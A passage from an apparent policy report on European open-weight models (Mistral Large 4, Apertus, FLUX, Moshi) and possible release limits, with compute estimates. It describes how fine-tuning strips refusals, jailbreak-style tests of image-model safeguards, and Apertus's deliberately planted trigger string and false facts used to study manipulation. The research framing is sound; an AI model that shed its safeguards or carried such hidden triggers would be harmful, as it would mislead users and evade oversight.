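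The extra training made little difference. Lautier ranked the released version fifth among open-weight models on the general index, and Mistral claims only the highest score among Western ones. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so these figures cannot be compared with scores from other versions of the index.

Mistral makes a bolder claim about programming, calling Large 4 the best open-weight model in the world for it. Its benchmark scores are close to those of its open-weight rivals. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test run by Cognition, Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3. Large 4 beat GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench but trailed it by one point on Artificial Analysis's broader index of programming agents. It used 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which lowers computing costs. In blind comparisons, graders working for the data company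 Surge preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64 per cent of prompts and to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 per cent.

Scores also depend on who reports them. Mistral reported 28 per cent for the preview on Terminal-Bench, whereas Journal du Net's table lists 22.7. On DeepSWE, a test built from real software engineering tasks, Mistral's chart put Large 4 ahead of GLM-5.3, 62 to 61 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). Journal du Net's table gives GLM-5.3 69 per cent and puts Large 4 well behind. The magazine's journalists also compared the preview with GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 on a few tasks of their own. They thought it excelled at writing French and at auditing code in which they had planted flaws, but found it weaker at programming and at analysing a financial document.

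Cybersecurity is the area where a government would be most likely to want a limit. Large 4 scored 51 per cent on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures whether a model can find a vulnerability in code, prove that it exists and repair it without breaking anything else. Artificial Analysis designed the index, but the figure comes from Mistral's announcement, and news.at noted that all the scores in the release came from the manufacturer. In Mistral's chart, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57 per cent and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56. Mistral nevertheless says in its summary that Large 4 leads open-weight models in defensive security.

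By this measure, two models that anyone could already download were better at cyber tasks than Large 4 when Mistral released it. Judged by this index, the release therefore gave the public no cyber ability that a limit could still have withheld. Their lead over Large 4 is small, however, and the order is different on one part of the index, CyberGym-E2E, which uses real memory-safety bugs in open-source programs. Large 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro tied on it at 79 per cent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76 per cent.

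### What a 96.6 per cent refusal rate can establish

Mistral reports that in its own tests, Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests on average, more than any other open model it tested. Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent, GLM-5.3 87 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51. Mistral used the cyber-related prompts from three published test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks in several steps using software tools.

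The result indicates that a person who downloads the model, changes nothing and asks it outright for help with an attack will usually get a refusal. The test sets are public, so a developer can train on similar prompts, and a high score may not carry over to requests worded differently.

The refusal rate is much weaker evidence about what a model would do for someone willing to alter its weights. Mistral warns that organisations hosting the model have to build their own filters, and further training can stop a model from refusing, as Casper and colleagues argued. A model that refused every request in the test and one that refused half of them could end up equally compliant after such training. They would then differ in how much knowledge about attacking computers each contains, which a refusal rate does not measure.

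Mistral's sales argument makes the 96.6 per cent figure even harder to interpret. The company advertises Large 4 to defenders as a model that does work other models refuse. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the preview solved 93 per cent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they declined parts of the task. Mistral's argument is reasonable because defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real. But attackers can use the same exploit, and a model can only tell the two apart by how the user describes the job. Someone who presents an attack as an authorised test may get help that the 96.6 per cent figure suggests is unavailable.

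The figure also covers only cyber requests. In May 2025, Euronews (2025) reported on tests of two earlier Mistral models, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, by Enkrypt AI, an American security and compliance company. The models' responses included ways to persuade a minor to meet for sex and to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in finding them, and the models are old. But Mistral was calling itself "transparent and trustworthy" at the time, so the results still show how far an outside test with different questions can depart from a developer's own description.

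A more useful test for a release decision would be to train away the model's refusals and then measure how well it carries out attacks compared with the best model already available for download. The partners with reduced moderation came closest to this. Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security company Sophos, said that advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from, according to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. Once the weights are published, monitoring is up to whoever runs a copy, and that person may be the attacker.

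### Estimating the training compute

Reports of the release give the number of chips and the length of the training run, but no total in FLOP. The Commission's hardware method, which starts from chips and running time, can supply one. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Each has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training took two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. At full speed the chips would have performed

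3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Large training runs fall well short of the chips' peak speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives and other chips finish their work. On the common assumption that the chips achieved 30 to 40 per cent of their peak, the total would be between 1.5 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese model released by October.

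This result depends far more on the running time and utilisation than on the number of chips. Journal du Net and Stanciuc both give 4,000 chips instead of 3,800, but the higher figure seems to be rounded and would add only 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning was still under way when Mistral announced the preview, and it is not clear whether the two months included the part already done. The table gives the total for 3,800 chips, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The last column adds the three weeks between the preview and the release to the two months.

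| Share of peak achieved | 45 days | 60 days | 81 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 30 per cent | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 per cent | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for their assumptions. During those weeks the same data centres were also serving the preview to customers, and reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently because the model spends much of its time generating text. The figures could instead be too low if Mistral trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chips' peak rate is about twice as high.

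The hardware estimate can be checked with the Commission's formula, which is based on active parameters and tokens. With 52 billion active parameters, 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 32 trillion tokens of training text, and the range of 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 corresponds to 48 to 64 trillion. Those are large amounts of text, and no token count has been published, so the chips may have done less useful work than assumed and the total may have fallen short of the threshold. On balance, the hardware figures make it more likely that Large 4 exceeded the threshold, though not by much. Mistral lists Large 3 as an ordinary general-purpose model in its legal documentation, but according to news.at, it does not give a classification in its documents for Large 4.

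It should be easier to tell where Mistral's next large models fall relative to compute thresholds. The cluster used to train Large 4 drew about 10 megawatts. Mistral aims for a gigawatt, a hundred times as much, to be shared by its customers and researchers. New funding takes a long time to become computing power. Lample said that the company bought the chips for Large 4 with its series B funding, and that the chips it paid for with series C would arrive only in the weeks after the October launch. If the 13,800 chips near Paris have the same peak rate and achieve 35 per cent of it, training on all of them for two months would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training for a little over three months would reach 10^26, the compute threshold in China's October draft.

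## Apertus and other publicly funded European models

Mistral publishes weights as part of a business plan, while governments, universities and the EU fund other European models and publish them as a public service. The best documented of these is Apertus, first released in September 2025 by the Swiss AI Initiative. The initiative is a collaboration between Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano.

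The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. CSCS provided the computing time on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Training the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of these chips for several months.

### Training data and publishers' opt-outs

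The team drew its text from the public web, along with code under permissive licences, mathematical pages and Wikipedia. The collection covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English. In the main multilingual source, 40 of these languages supply nearly 98 per cent of the documents.

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Dataset builders who follow these files usually apply the version in force on the day of the crawl, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 would still have its 2019 articles in the data. The Swiss team applied the January 2025 files to everything collected since 2013. It checked the million English domains and the million domains in other languages that contributed the most text. If a site blocked any of 11 AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team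 removed its text, which reduced the English tokens by about 8 per cent and the multilingual ones by about 4 per cent.

The method has gaps. The team kept smaller sites without checking them, along with sites whose file it could not retrieve. An article from a newspaper that had opted out would also remain in the data if another site had copied it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and dropped the 5 per cent of documents that their classifiers rated most toxic in each of nine languages. They filtered the data because users can train away safeguards added later, which is much the same reason that some Chinese developers leave out material on cyberattacks. The Apertus filters target copyright, privacy and toxicity, but not dangerous technical knowledge.

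### Limiting memorisation

A model that can recite its training text may breach copyright or expose private details. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict every token in a passage. The Swiss team used Goldfish loss, which ignores about one token in 50 when scoring the model's predictions. It chooses which tokens to ignore based on the 50 tokens before them, so it ignores the same ones every time a passage appears. The model is not trained to predict those tokens, so its recitation tends to go wrong when it reaches one.

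To test for memorization, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. It gave the finished model the start of each passage and measured how closely the continuation matched the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was about 0.18, the same as for passages the model had never seen.

Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous texts that also appear on many websites, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Line breaks differ between copies, and a shift of a single token changes which tokens the method ignores, so the model could learn from one copy what it missed in another. The method may have the same weakness with popular copyrighted texts that many sites reproduce, such as song lyrics.

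### What the project publishes beyond the weights

The Swiss team releases its training code, tests, intermediate checkpoints, and the scripts that rebuild the training data, all under permissive terms. A researcher with enough computing power can therefore repeat the whole process, which is impossible with Mistral's models, or look up what data the model was trained on.

The published material includes a few false facts about Pokémon and some conversations in which a particular string of characters makes the model answer in German. The team inserted these deliberately to study whether such manipulation survives later training. It chose harmless examples and posted them for others to examine.

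### Benchmarks and independent criticism

Apertus's strongest results are on multilingual tasks. On XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in several languages, the 70-billion-parameter base model beat every other model in the comparison, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of about the same size. The version trained to follow instructions translated between German and six varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, better than Meta's Llama 3.3.

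Apertus is much weaker in general knowledge and mathematics. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 69.6 per cent, against 87.5 for Llama 3.3 and 86.6 for Qwen2.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems it scored 30.8, about half Llama's 60.3. Llama also did better on the Apertus team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, scoring 74.3 to Apertus's 67.2. OLMo 2, an American model whose data and code are also public, scored 77.9 on MMLU with less than half the parameters, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the leading fully open model.

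Some users were harsher, calling the model "unusable" within weeks of the launch, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch. His estimate deserves some weight because Artificialy has a commercial interest in the model's success.

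Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but had not used it in any client project by September 2026. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first version and more likely to indicate when it lacked information, but worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources. Some errors were not caused by the model. For example, the tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population because its search component had failed to pick the latest source.

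Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer has to do without some data, which affects performance. Missing data can't explain the whole gap, since OLMo 2 is also open. The first Apertus had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that other developers use to improve mathematics and programming.

### New versions and uses in 2026

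In June 2026 the team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, and on 24 July it released Apertus 1.5 in the same two sizes as before. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the team continued training the existing models, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more. The new version accepts images and, experimentally, speech. It can reason before it answers and take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before.

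The canton of Ticino translates government documents with a version of the smaller Apertus model adapted by Artificialy. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages and does not want to send them to an outside service. In Basel, the online newsroom Bajour runs Apertus on its own machines to draft a newsletter and search the debates of the cantonal parliament, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Medical researchers have built clinical models on Apertus.

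By September, Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative models. His counts are a better guide to use than downloads, since automated systems can download the same model repeatedly.

Political uncertainty about American models has strengthened the case for Apertus. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told a Zurich conference in October that Switzerland could not count on access to foreign AI. Blick cites the June order against Anthropic as an example.

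### Training compute and the 10^25 threshold

Apertus is a dense model, so the Commission's rule of six operations per parameter per token applies without adjustment:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead counted the operations in each part of the network and got 6.74 × 10^24. This is 7 per cent higher, mainly because it includes the operations that compare each token with others in the same passage, which the short rule leaves out. The smaller model used about a tenth as much compute.

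Both estimates put the first Apertus at roughly two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The Act therefore does not presume that the model poses systemic risk, and the universities avoid the extra duties for that category. However, the Commission counts compute cumulatively and version 1.5 continues from the first, so the margin is shrinking. With 17 trillion tokens in all, the larger model reaches about 7.1 × 10^24 by the short rule, or 7.6 × 10^24 if each token took as much compute as in the team's count. It would exceed the threshold at 22 to 24 trillion tokens, or sooner if later fine-tuning used a lot of compute.

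Apertus 2.0 may well cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Blick describes it as the largest model that the team's own infrastructure can train, and reported in October that training was already under way on thousands of chips. The release is due in 2027. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that repeating the first 70-billion-parameter run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, allowing for interruptions. At that pace, the same chips would reach the threshold in about 134 days.

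If the Swiss chips have the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100, they averaged only about a fifth of that speed over those 90 days. The estimate for Mistral Large 4 assumed 30 to 40 per cent of peak speed, so it may be too high.

### Other publicly funded models

The EU and several national governments have paid for similar projects. The table shows the status of the main ones in late 2025, soon after Apertus was released. At that point, OpenEuroLLM and GPT-NL had not yet released their main models.

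| Project | Public funder | Size (billion parameters) | Licence | Status in late 2025 | Open beyond the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss federal institutes and CSCS | 70 | Permissive open-source | Released September 2025 | Data scripts, code, checkpoints, tests |
| EuroLLM | EU research funds and supercomputers | 22 | Apache 2.0 | 9-billion version released, 22-billion in preview | Data and code |
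| OpenEuroLLM | EU's Digital Europe Programme | – | Open-source, planned | Three-year project begun February 2025 | Data, code and tests planned |
| TildeOpen (Latvia) | European Commission, as supercomputer time | 30 | CC BY 4.0 | Released September 2025 | Not assessed |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Dutch government | – | Paid licence planned for commercial users | In development | Not assessed |

The entry on EuroLLM's openness follows Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who class the model as fully open but did not assess TildeOpen or GPT-NL. They also tested national models with 7 billion parameters from Italy (Minerva), Spain (Salamandra) and Germany (Teuken). None scored above 53 per cent on MMLU, while the preview of EuroLLM's largest model scored 65.3, only four points behind the much larger Apertus.

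All the listed models are small by the standards of the AI Act. Training a model the size of TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters, would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP even with as much text as Apertus was trained on. OpenEuroLLM has a total budget of about €37 million, spread over some 20 organisations, while Mistral raised €3 billion in a single round.

### What a public funder can control

A public funder can set terms that would make little sense to a private investor who expects a return. The Swiss team left out data to respect opt-outs, devoted part of training to languages with few paying customers, and lets any company host Apertus without the commercial agreement that Mistral requires for Large 4. More than ten providers host it, including Swisscom.

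Public developers have also consulted residents about how a model should behave. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles drawing on Swiss constitutional values and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. On average, 97 per cent of those who took a side agreed. The sample was small and the principles were broad, such as preventing harm and respecting privacy, so the survey provides little evidence of residents' views on harder choices like whether to publish a dangerous model.

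Control over computing time is the strongest means a state has of imposing a release limit on Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative depends on Alps, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people dispute how much of the public supply Apertus should use. A state that wanted to accept a US–China limit could make compliance a condition of its next grant of computing time, without the new law or grounds in the AI Act that it would need to stop Mistral. But universities guard their independence, and the condition would not affect weights that are already public.

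Public funding doesn't guarantee openness either, since a public body can decide to keep control of a model it paid for. GPT-NL, for example, plans to charge commercial users and share the income with publishers that supply its data. Restricting Apertus would be harder, because openness is the Swiss project's main justification. CSCS (2026) describes the project's goal as an open alternative to proprietary commercial models. If Apertus 2.0 turned out to be dangerous, withholding only the final version might not be enough, since the team usually publishes intermediate checkpoints too.

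Some evidence suggests that public developers will follow rules made elsewhere. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative advertised Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements", although Switzerland is outside the EU. Following the Act makes the model easier to use in the EU, but a limit agreed between the United States and China would offer no comparable benefit unless one of them made compliance a condition for getting something Switzerland needs, such as chips.

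### Whether these models could undercut a frontier limit

For now, Apertus would not add to what cyberattackers can already do, because stronger models are free to download. Apertus 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, according to Artificialy. GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be more useful for an attack.

The hardware for a much larger public model exists. China's October draft sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. At the pace of the first Apertus run, the whole of Alps would take about 17 months to reach it. JUPITER, the EU's largest supercomputer, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type and would need about seven and a half months. These figures assume that one project uses every chip and that training scales perfectly. Climate scientists, physicists and others share both machines, so a run of that size would require a political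 decision months before there was a model to release.

A lower or differently designed limit could still affect public projects. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP might cover Apertus 2.0 but not more capable models trained with less compute. A rule like the top-ten condition in China's draft might cover a small model because it is among the best at translating a minority language. Apertus 2.0 is a more serious candidate for a limit based on dangerous capabilities, because its team is concentrating on programming, mathematics and completing long tasks unaided, skills that are also useful in cyberattacks.

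Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first release only lightly for such dangers. They tried the models by hand on topics that included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and found nothing they thought justified a delay. They did not try to make the models resistant to users trying to trick them, reasoning that the organisations running the models should add their own filters. This was defensible for a model well behind the frontier, but it would be a weak basis for releasing one that matched the best downloadable models.

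American or Chinese limits might also slow public projects. The Swiss team used Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, to judge how well answers followed its charter, and a model derived from Meta's Llama to rate ordinary answers. If Washington and Beijing stopped new open releases, European universities could keep the copies they have, but they would have to find newer evaluation models in Europe or build their own.

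## Black Forest Labs, Kyutai and other private European developers

Private investors and donors fund most of Europe's other open-weight models, few of which are large general-purpose language models. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image and video models, and Kyutai, in Paris, makes speech models. Several smaller companies adapt language models first trained in China or the United States. A limit aimed at preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons would not apply to most of the models these developers publish today. But the developers depend on American investors and chips and on foreign weights, so the American and Chinese governments could affect their work without such a limit.

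### Black Forest Labs and its licences

The founders of Black Forest Labs helped invent the technique behind most open image generators. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the model to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a written prompt. Robin Rombach and his colleagues at German universities greatly reduced the computing power this takes by having the model work on a compressed version of each picture. Their best-known model, Stable Diffusion, ran on home computers, and the London company Stability AI published the model's weights in August 2022.

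Rombach and several colleagues later left Stability AI. They launched Black Forest Labs in August 2024 with the FLUX.1 image models and $31 million from the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Its total funding has since passed $450 million. Salesforce Ventures and AMP led the largest round, which raised $300 million in December 2025 and valued the company at $3.25 billion. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs* lists Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, General Catalyst and Temasek among the other participants. Of the investors named here, only Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, is not American.

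Its largest known customers are American too. Sacra, a market research firm, estimates that the company's annualized revenue was $96 million in August 2025. A month later Meta signed a contract worth $140 million, nearly half of the roughly $300 million in contracts that Black Forest Labs then had with partners including Adobe, Canva and Snap.

Black Forest Labs sells access to its best models and publishes smaller or less capable ones. In the FLUX.2 family, released from November 2025, Pro and Flex run only on hosted services, while Dev is downloadable but requires a paid licence for commercial use, according to *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models*. Of the two smaller Klein models, the one with 9 billion parameters has a non-commercial licence and the one with 4 billion has the Apache 2.0 licence. In October 2026 the company published FLUX 3 Image Klein under its own "Kommunity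 License", which lets companies with annual revenue below $5 million use the model commercially for free, according to kv.by's *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*.

Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require businesses that pay to run Dev on their own machines to report how many images they generate and to delete the model when the licence ends. The deletion requirement is the closest thing an open-weight developer has to a recall, but it works only with customers who signed a contract and obey it.

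These contracts also bring a German developer partly under American law. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* is governed by Delaware law and names an American corporation, Black Forest Labs Inc., as licensor and copyright holder. Users may not breach American export controls, and the company can end the licence at any time by giving notice. Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service*, revised in August 2026, are between European customers of the hosted models and a German company, BFL GmbH, but the weights that Europeans download under the non-commercial licence still come from the American corporation. The US Department of Commerce could therefore send Black Forest Labs Inc. an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, without going through German or EU authorities. As in Anthropic's case, it is unclear whether the department has the power to stop a company from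 publishing weights.

Outsiders can modify the FLUX models but cannot rebuild them. The European Open Source AI Index found no training data, training code or hardware information for FLUX.2 Dev. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* describes the data only as a proprietary mix that includes privately acquired material, usage data and synthetic data.

### From pictures to robots

In July 2026 Black Forest Labs introduced FLUX 3, which trains on images, video and audio together. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), each kind of data records the same physical events incompletely, so the sound of an impact, for example, helps a model learn how the objects move. The company's *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) reports that predicting video took over 95 per cent of the computation. FLUX 3 can generate clips of up to 20 seconds with sound. Evaluators preferred its clips to those of Runway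 Gen-4.5 in 77 per cent of comparisons, but the figure was only 52 per cent against the strongest rivals, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash. The company ran these tests itself, and The Decoder noted that no independent ones were available.

FLUX 3 Image Klein, the version that anyone can download, has 5.6 billion parameters and needs as little as 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that the model ranked first among open image models in the company's internal evaluations and scored 91 Elo points higher than the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein. A lead of that size means that people should prefer the new model's picture in about 63 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. The parameter count excludes the text encoder, a separate language model that reads the prompt. The company used one of Alibaba's Qwen models as the text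 encoder for the FLUX.2 Klein models.

The company also publishes FLUX 3 Action, a model with 7 billion parameters that controls robots. It predicts the next two seconds of a robot's camera video and the movements the robot should make. Its best version completed 43 per cent of the tasks in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, against 37 per cent for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano, which has 16 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026). FLUX-mimic, a separate model that the company built with mimic robotics on an early version of FLUX 3, has controlled robots in tests at Audi. Rombach told a German government summit in November that such "world models" learn an intuitive physics and can run on a device without the cloud, krone.at reported.

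Robot control has clearer military uses than image generation, and export authorities already license many kinds of robotic equipment. The non-commercial licence for FLUX.2 bars military use, but an army that has the weights could ignore it. For now, authorities are unlikely to restrict exports of a model that fails more than half of its simulated tasks.

### Deepfakes and the limits of built-in safeguards

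The best-documented harm from open image models is fake sexual imagery of real people, including children. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread to decisions that developers made before release. OpenAI kept its 2022 image model DALL-E 2 behind an API and filtered its training data, prompts and outputs. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make such images of particular people. A few months later, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on poorly filtered web data. The model's licence was effectively unenforceable, and users could easily switch off its filter.

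Users mostly adapt image models with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. An add-on can teach a model a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, nearly all on the sharing site Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. In a closer study of 15,349 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, 29 per cent of those built on FLUX depicted identifiable people, against 7 per cent of those built on Stable Diffusion. Of the people depicted, 96 per cent were women.

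Uploads of such models also jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out. FLUX is a plausible cause because it was better than earlier open models and cheap to adapt, but the timing does not prove that it caused the increase. Hawkins and colleagues judged the variants by their names and descriptions, without generating any images. Many variants may have had harmless uses, although none of the Hugging Face descriptions they examined mentioned the consent of the person shown.

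Black Forest Labs has since added safeguards. It removes pornographic images and known child abuse material from its training data with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity it joined in March 2025. It then trains the model further to suppress sexual images of real people and children, supplies filters with the weights, and asks websites to take down abusive versions. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes tests by Cinder, an outside company, using about 3,800 prompts designed to get past these measures. The five FLUX.2 models produced unlawful material less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, and the further training had cut failures by 77 to 98 per cent.

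The company published those results only as fractions of the failure rate of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a regulator cannot tell from them how often FLUX.2 fails. Cinder also did not test the model after fine-tuning or with an added LoRA file, the methods people used to make most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this gap but expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an abuser needs. Kamachee and colleagues agree that such obstacles reduce harm even when they cannot prevent it. Measuring how many hours of fine-tuning it takes to undo the safeguards would show how large the obstacle is.

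The pattern may recur with video. Kamachee and colleagues found that a few open models, above all Alibaba's Wan, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos. Black Forest Labs had not released any video weights at the time of the study. The company would face the same choice with the video version of FLUX 3, and its founders' earlier work is the main precedent for what can go wrong.

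At the G7 summit in June 2026, Rombach conceded to Trump, Macron and other leaders that open models can be hard to withdraw, and he called for safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). He also warned that "a focus on suppression over diffusion" would leave the world dependent on a handful of firms. His company would therefore probably accept rules about particular harms more readily than a general limit on publishing weights.

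### Kyutai

Kyutai is a non-profit research laboratory that three donors founded in Paris in November 2023 with nearly €300 million. The donors were Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire; Rodolphe Saadé, the French head of the shipping company CMA CGM; and Eric Schmidt, the American former chief executive of Google. The laboratory has no products to protect, and it publishes its research and most of its models.

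Kyutai's best-known model is Moshi, a voice assistant that can listen and speak at the same time. Most earlier assistants turned speech into text, passed the text to a language model and turned the reply back into speech, which took several seconds and lost the speaker's tone. Moshi works on sound directly, using a separate program, Mimi, to compress speech into 12.5 small packets a second. It processes the user's packets as they arrive and predicts its own, along with the text of its upcoming speech. Predicting this text makes its answers more coherent. Moshi responds in about a fifth of a second.

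Kyutai published Moshi's weights in September 2024 under CC BY 4.0, a licence that allows any use, including commercial use, if the user credits the laboratory. Kyutai's later releases include Hibiki, which translates French speech into English as the speaker talks, and models that transcribe speech or read text aloud. Most of these have the same licence.

Moshi is far below any compute threshold under discussion. Kyutai first trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens of English text. By the Commission's formula, this took

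C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP,

less than 1 per cent of the AI Act's 10^25. Kyutai then trained it on about 7 million hours of audio. At 12.5 steps a second, one pass over that much audio comes to about 3.2 × 10^11 steps and adds roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The laboratory has also voluntarily limited a release. When it published its text-to-speech model in July 2025, it withheld the component that copies a voice from a short recording, to prevent people from cloning others' voices without consent, and supplied a set of ready-made voices instead. But in January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, a much smaller model that can clone voices and runs on an ordinary laptop.

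In December 2025, Neil Zeghidour and other Kyutai researchers launched Gradium, a company that sells speech models through an API. It raised $70 million from investors led by FirstMark Capital of New York and Eurazeo of Paris, and Kyutai's three donors also invested. Kyutai, a non-profit, can continue to publish its research while Gradium keeps its own improvements closed.

### Smaller developers and foreign weights

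Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business, and the company turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI models, including those of other developers. It still does research on models, and in 2025 it published several that process raw text without first splitting it into tokens, including some converted from Meta's Llama 3.1.

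H Company, in Paris, builds agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It published its Holo models in 2025. It made them by giving further training on computer tasks to Alibaba's Qwen models, which can interpret images. The smaller Holo models have an Apache licence, while the largest are for research only.

Multiverse Computing, in San Sebastián, shrinks other developers' models by replacing their large tables of weights with chains of smaller ones that preserve most of the information. In early 2026 it published HyperNova 60B, which has about half the parameters of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It had earlier announced a version of China's DeepSeek R1 that was 55 per cent smaller and no longer refused questions on subjects that Beijing censors.

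Multiverse's edited version of DeepSeek is legitimate and arguably useful, but it shows how a company could undercut a release limit without training a large model. Tencent and Moonshot now weaken the cyber abilities of some models before publishing them. A European company with suitable data and expertise could train those abilities back in and publish the result, though there is no sign that any of these European companies intends to.

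Two other French companies work on a smaller scale. LightOn, which is listed on the Paris stock exchange, publishes search models and a 1-billion-parameter model that reads scanned documents. It assembled the document model from Mistral and Qwen components. Pleias trains its own models from scratch on public-domain, openly licensed and synthetic text. Its Baguettotron model, released in November 2025, has 321 million parameters.

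The table compares these developers. For all of them except Black Forest Labs, it gives the position at the turn of 2025 and 2026.

| Developer | Type of open model | Licence | Main backers | Origin of base weights | Closest to a security limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Images, robot control | Mixed, from Apache 2.0 to non-commercial | American | Own, with foreign text encoders | Robot control |
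| Kyutai | Speech | Mostly CC BY 4.0 | French, one American | Own | Voice cloning |
| Aleph Alpha | Language | Non-commercial | German | Own and Meta | General language ability |
| H Company | Computer-use agents | Apache 2.0 or research only | French and American | Alibaba | Acting unaided on a computer |
| Multiverse | Compressed language models | Apache 2.0 for HyperNova | Spanish, British, American and Japanese | OpenAI, DeepSeek and others | Programming, inherited from the original |
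| LightOn | Search, document reading | Apache 2.0 | Shareholders on the Paris exchange | Mistral and Alibaba, among others | None obvious |
| Pleias | Small language models | Apache 2.0 | French, with public computing time | Own | None obvious |

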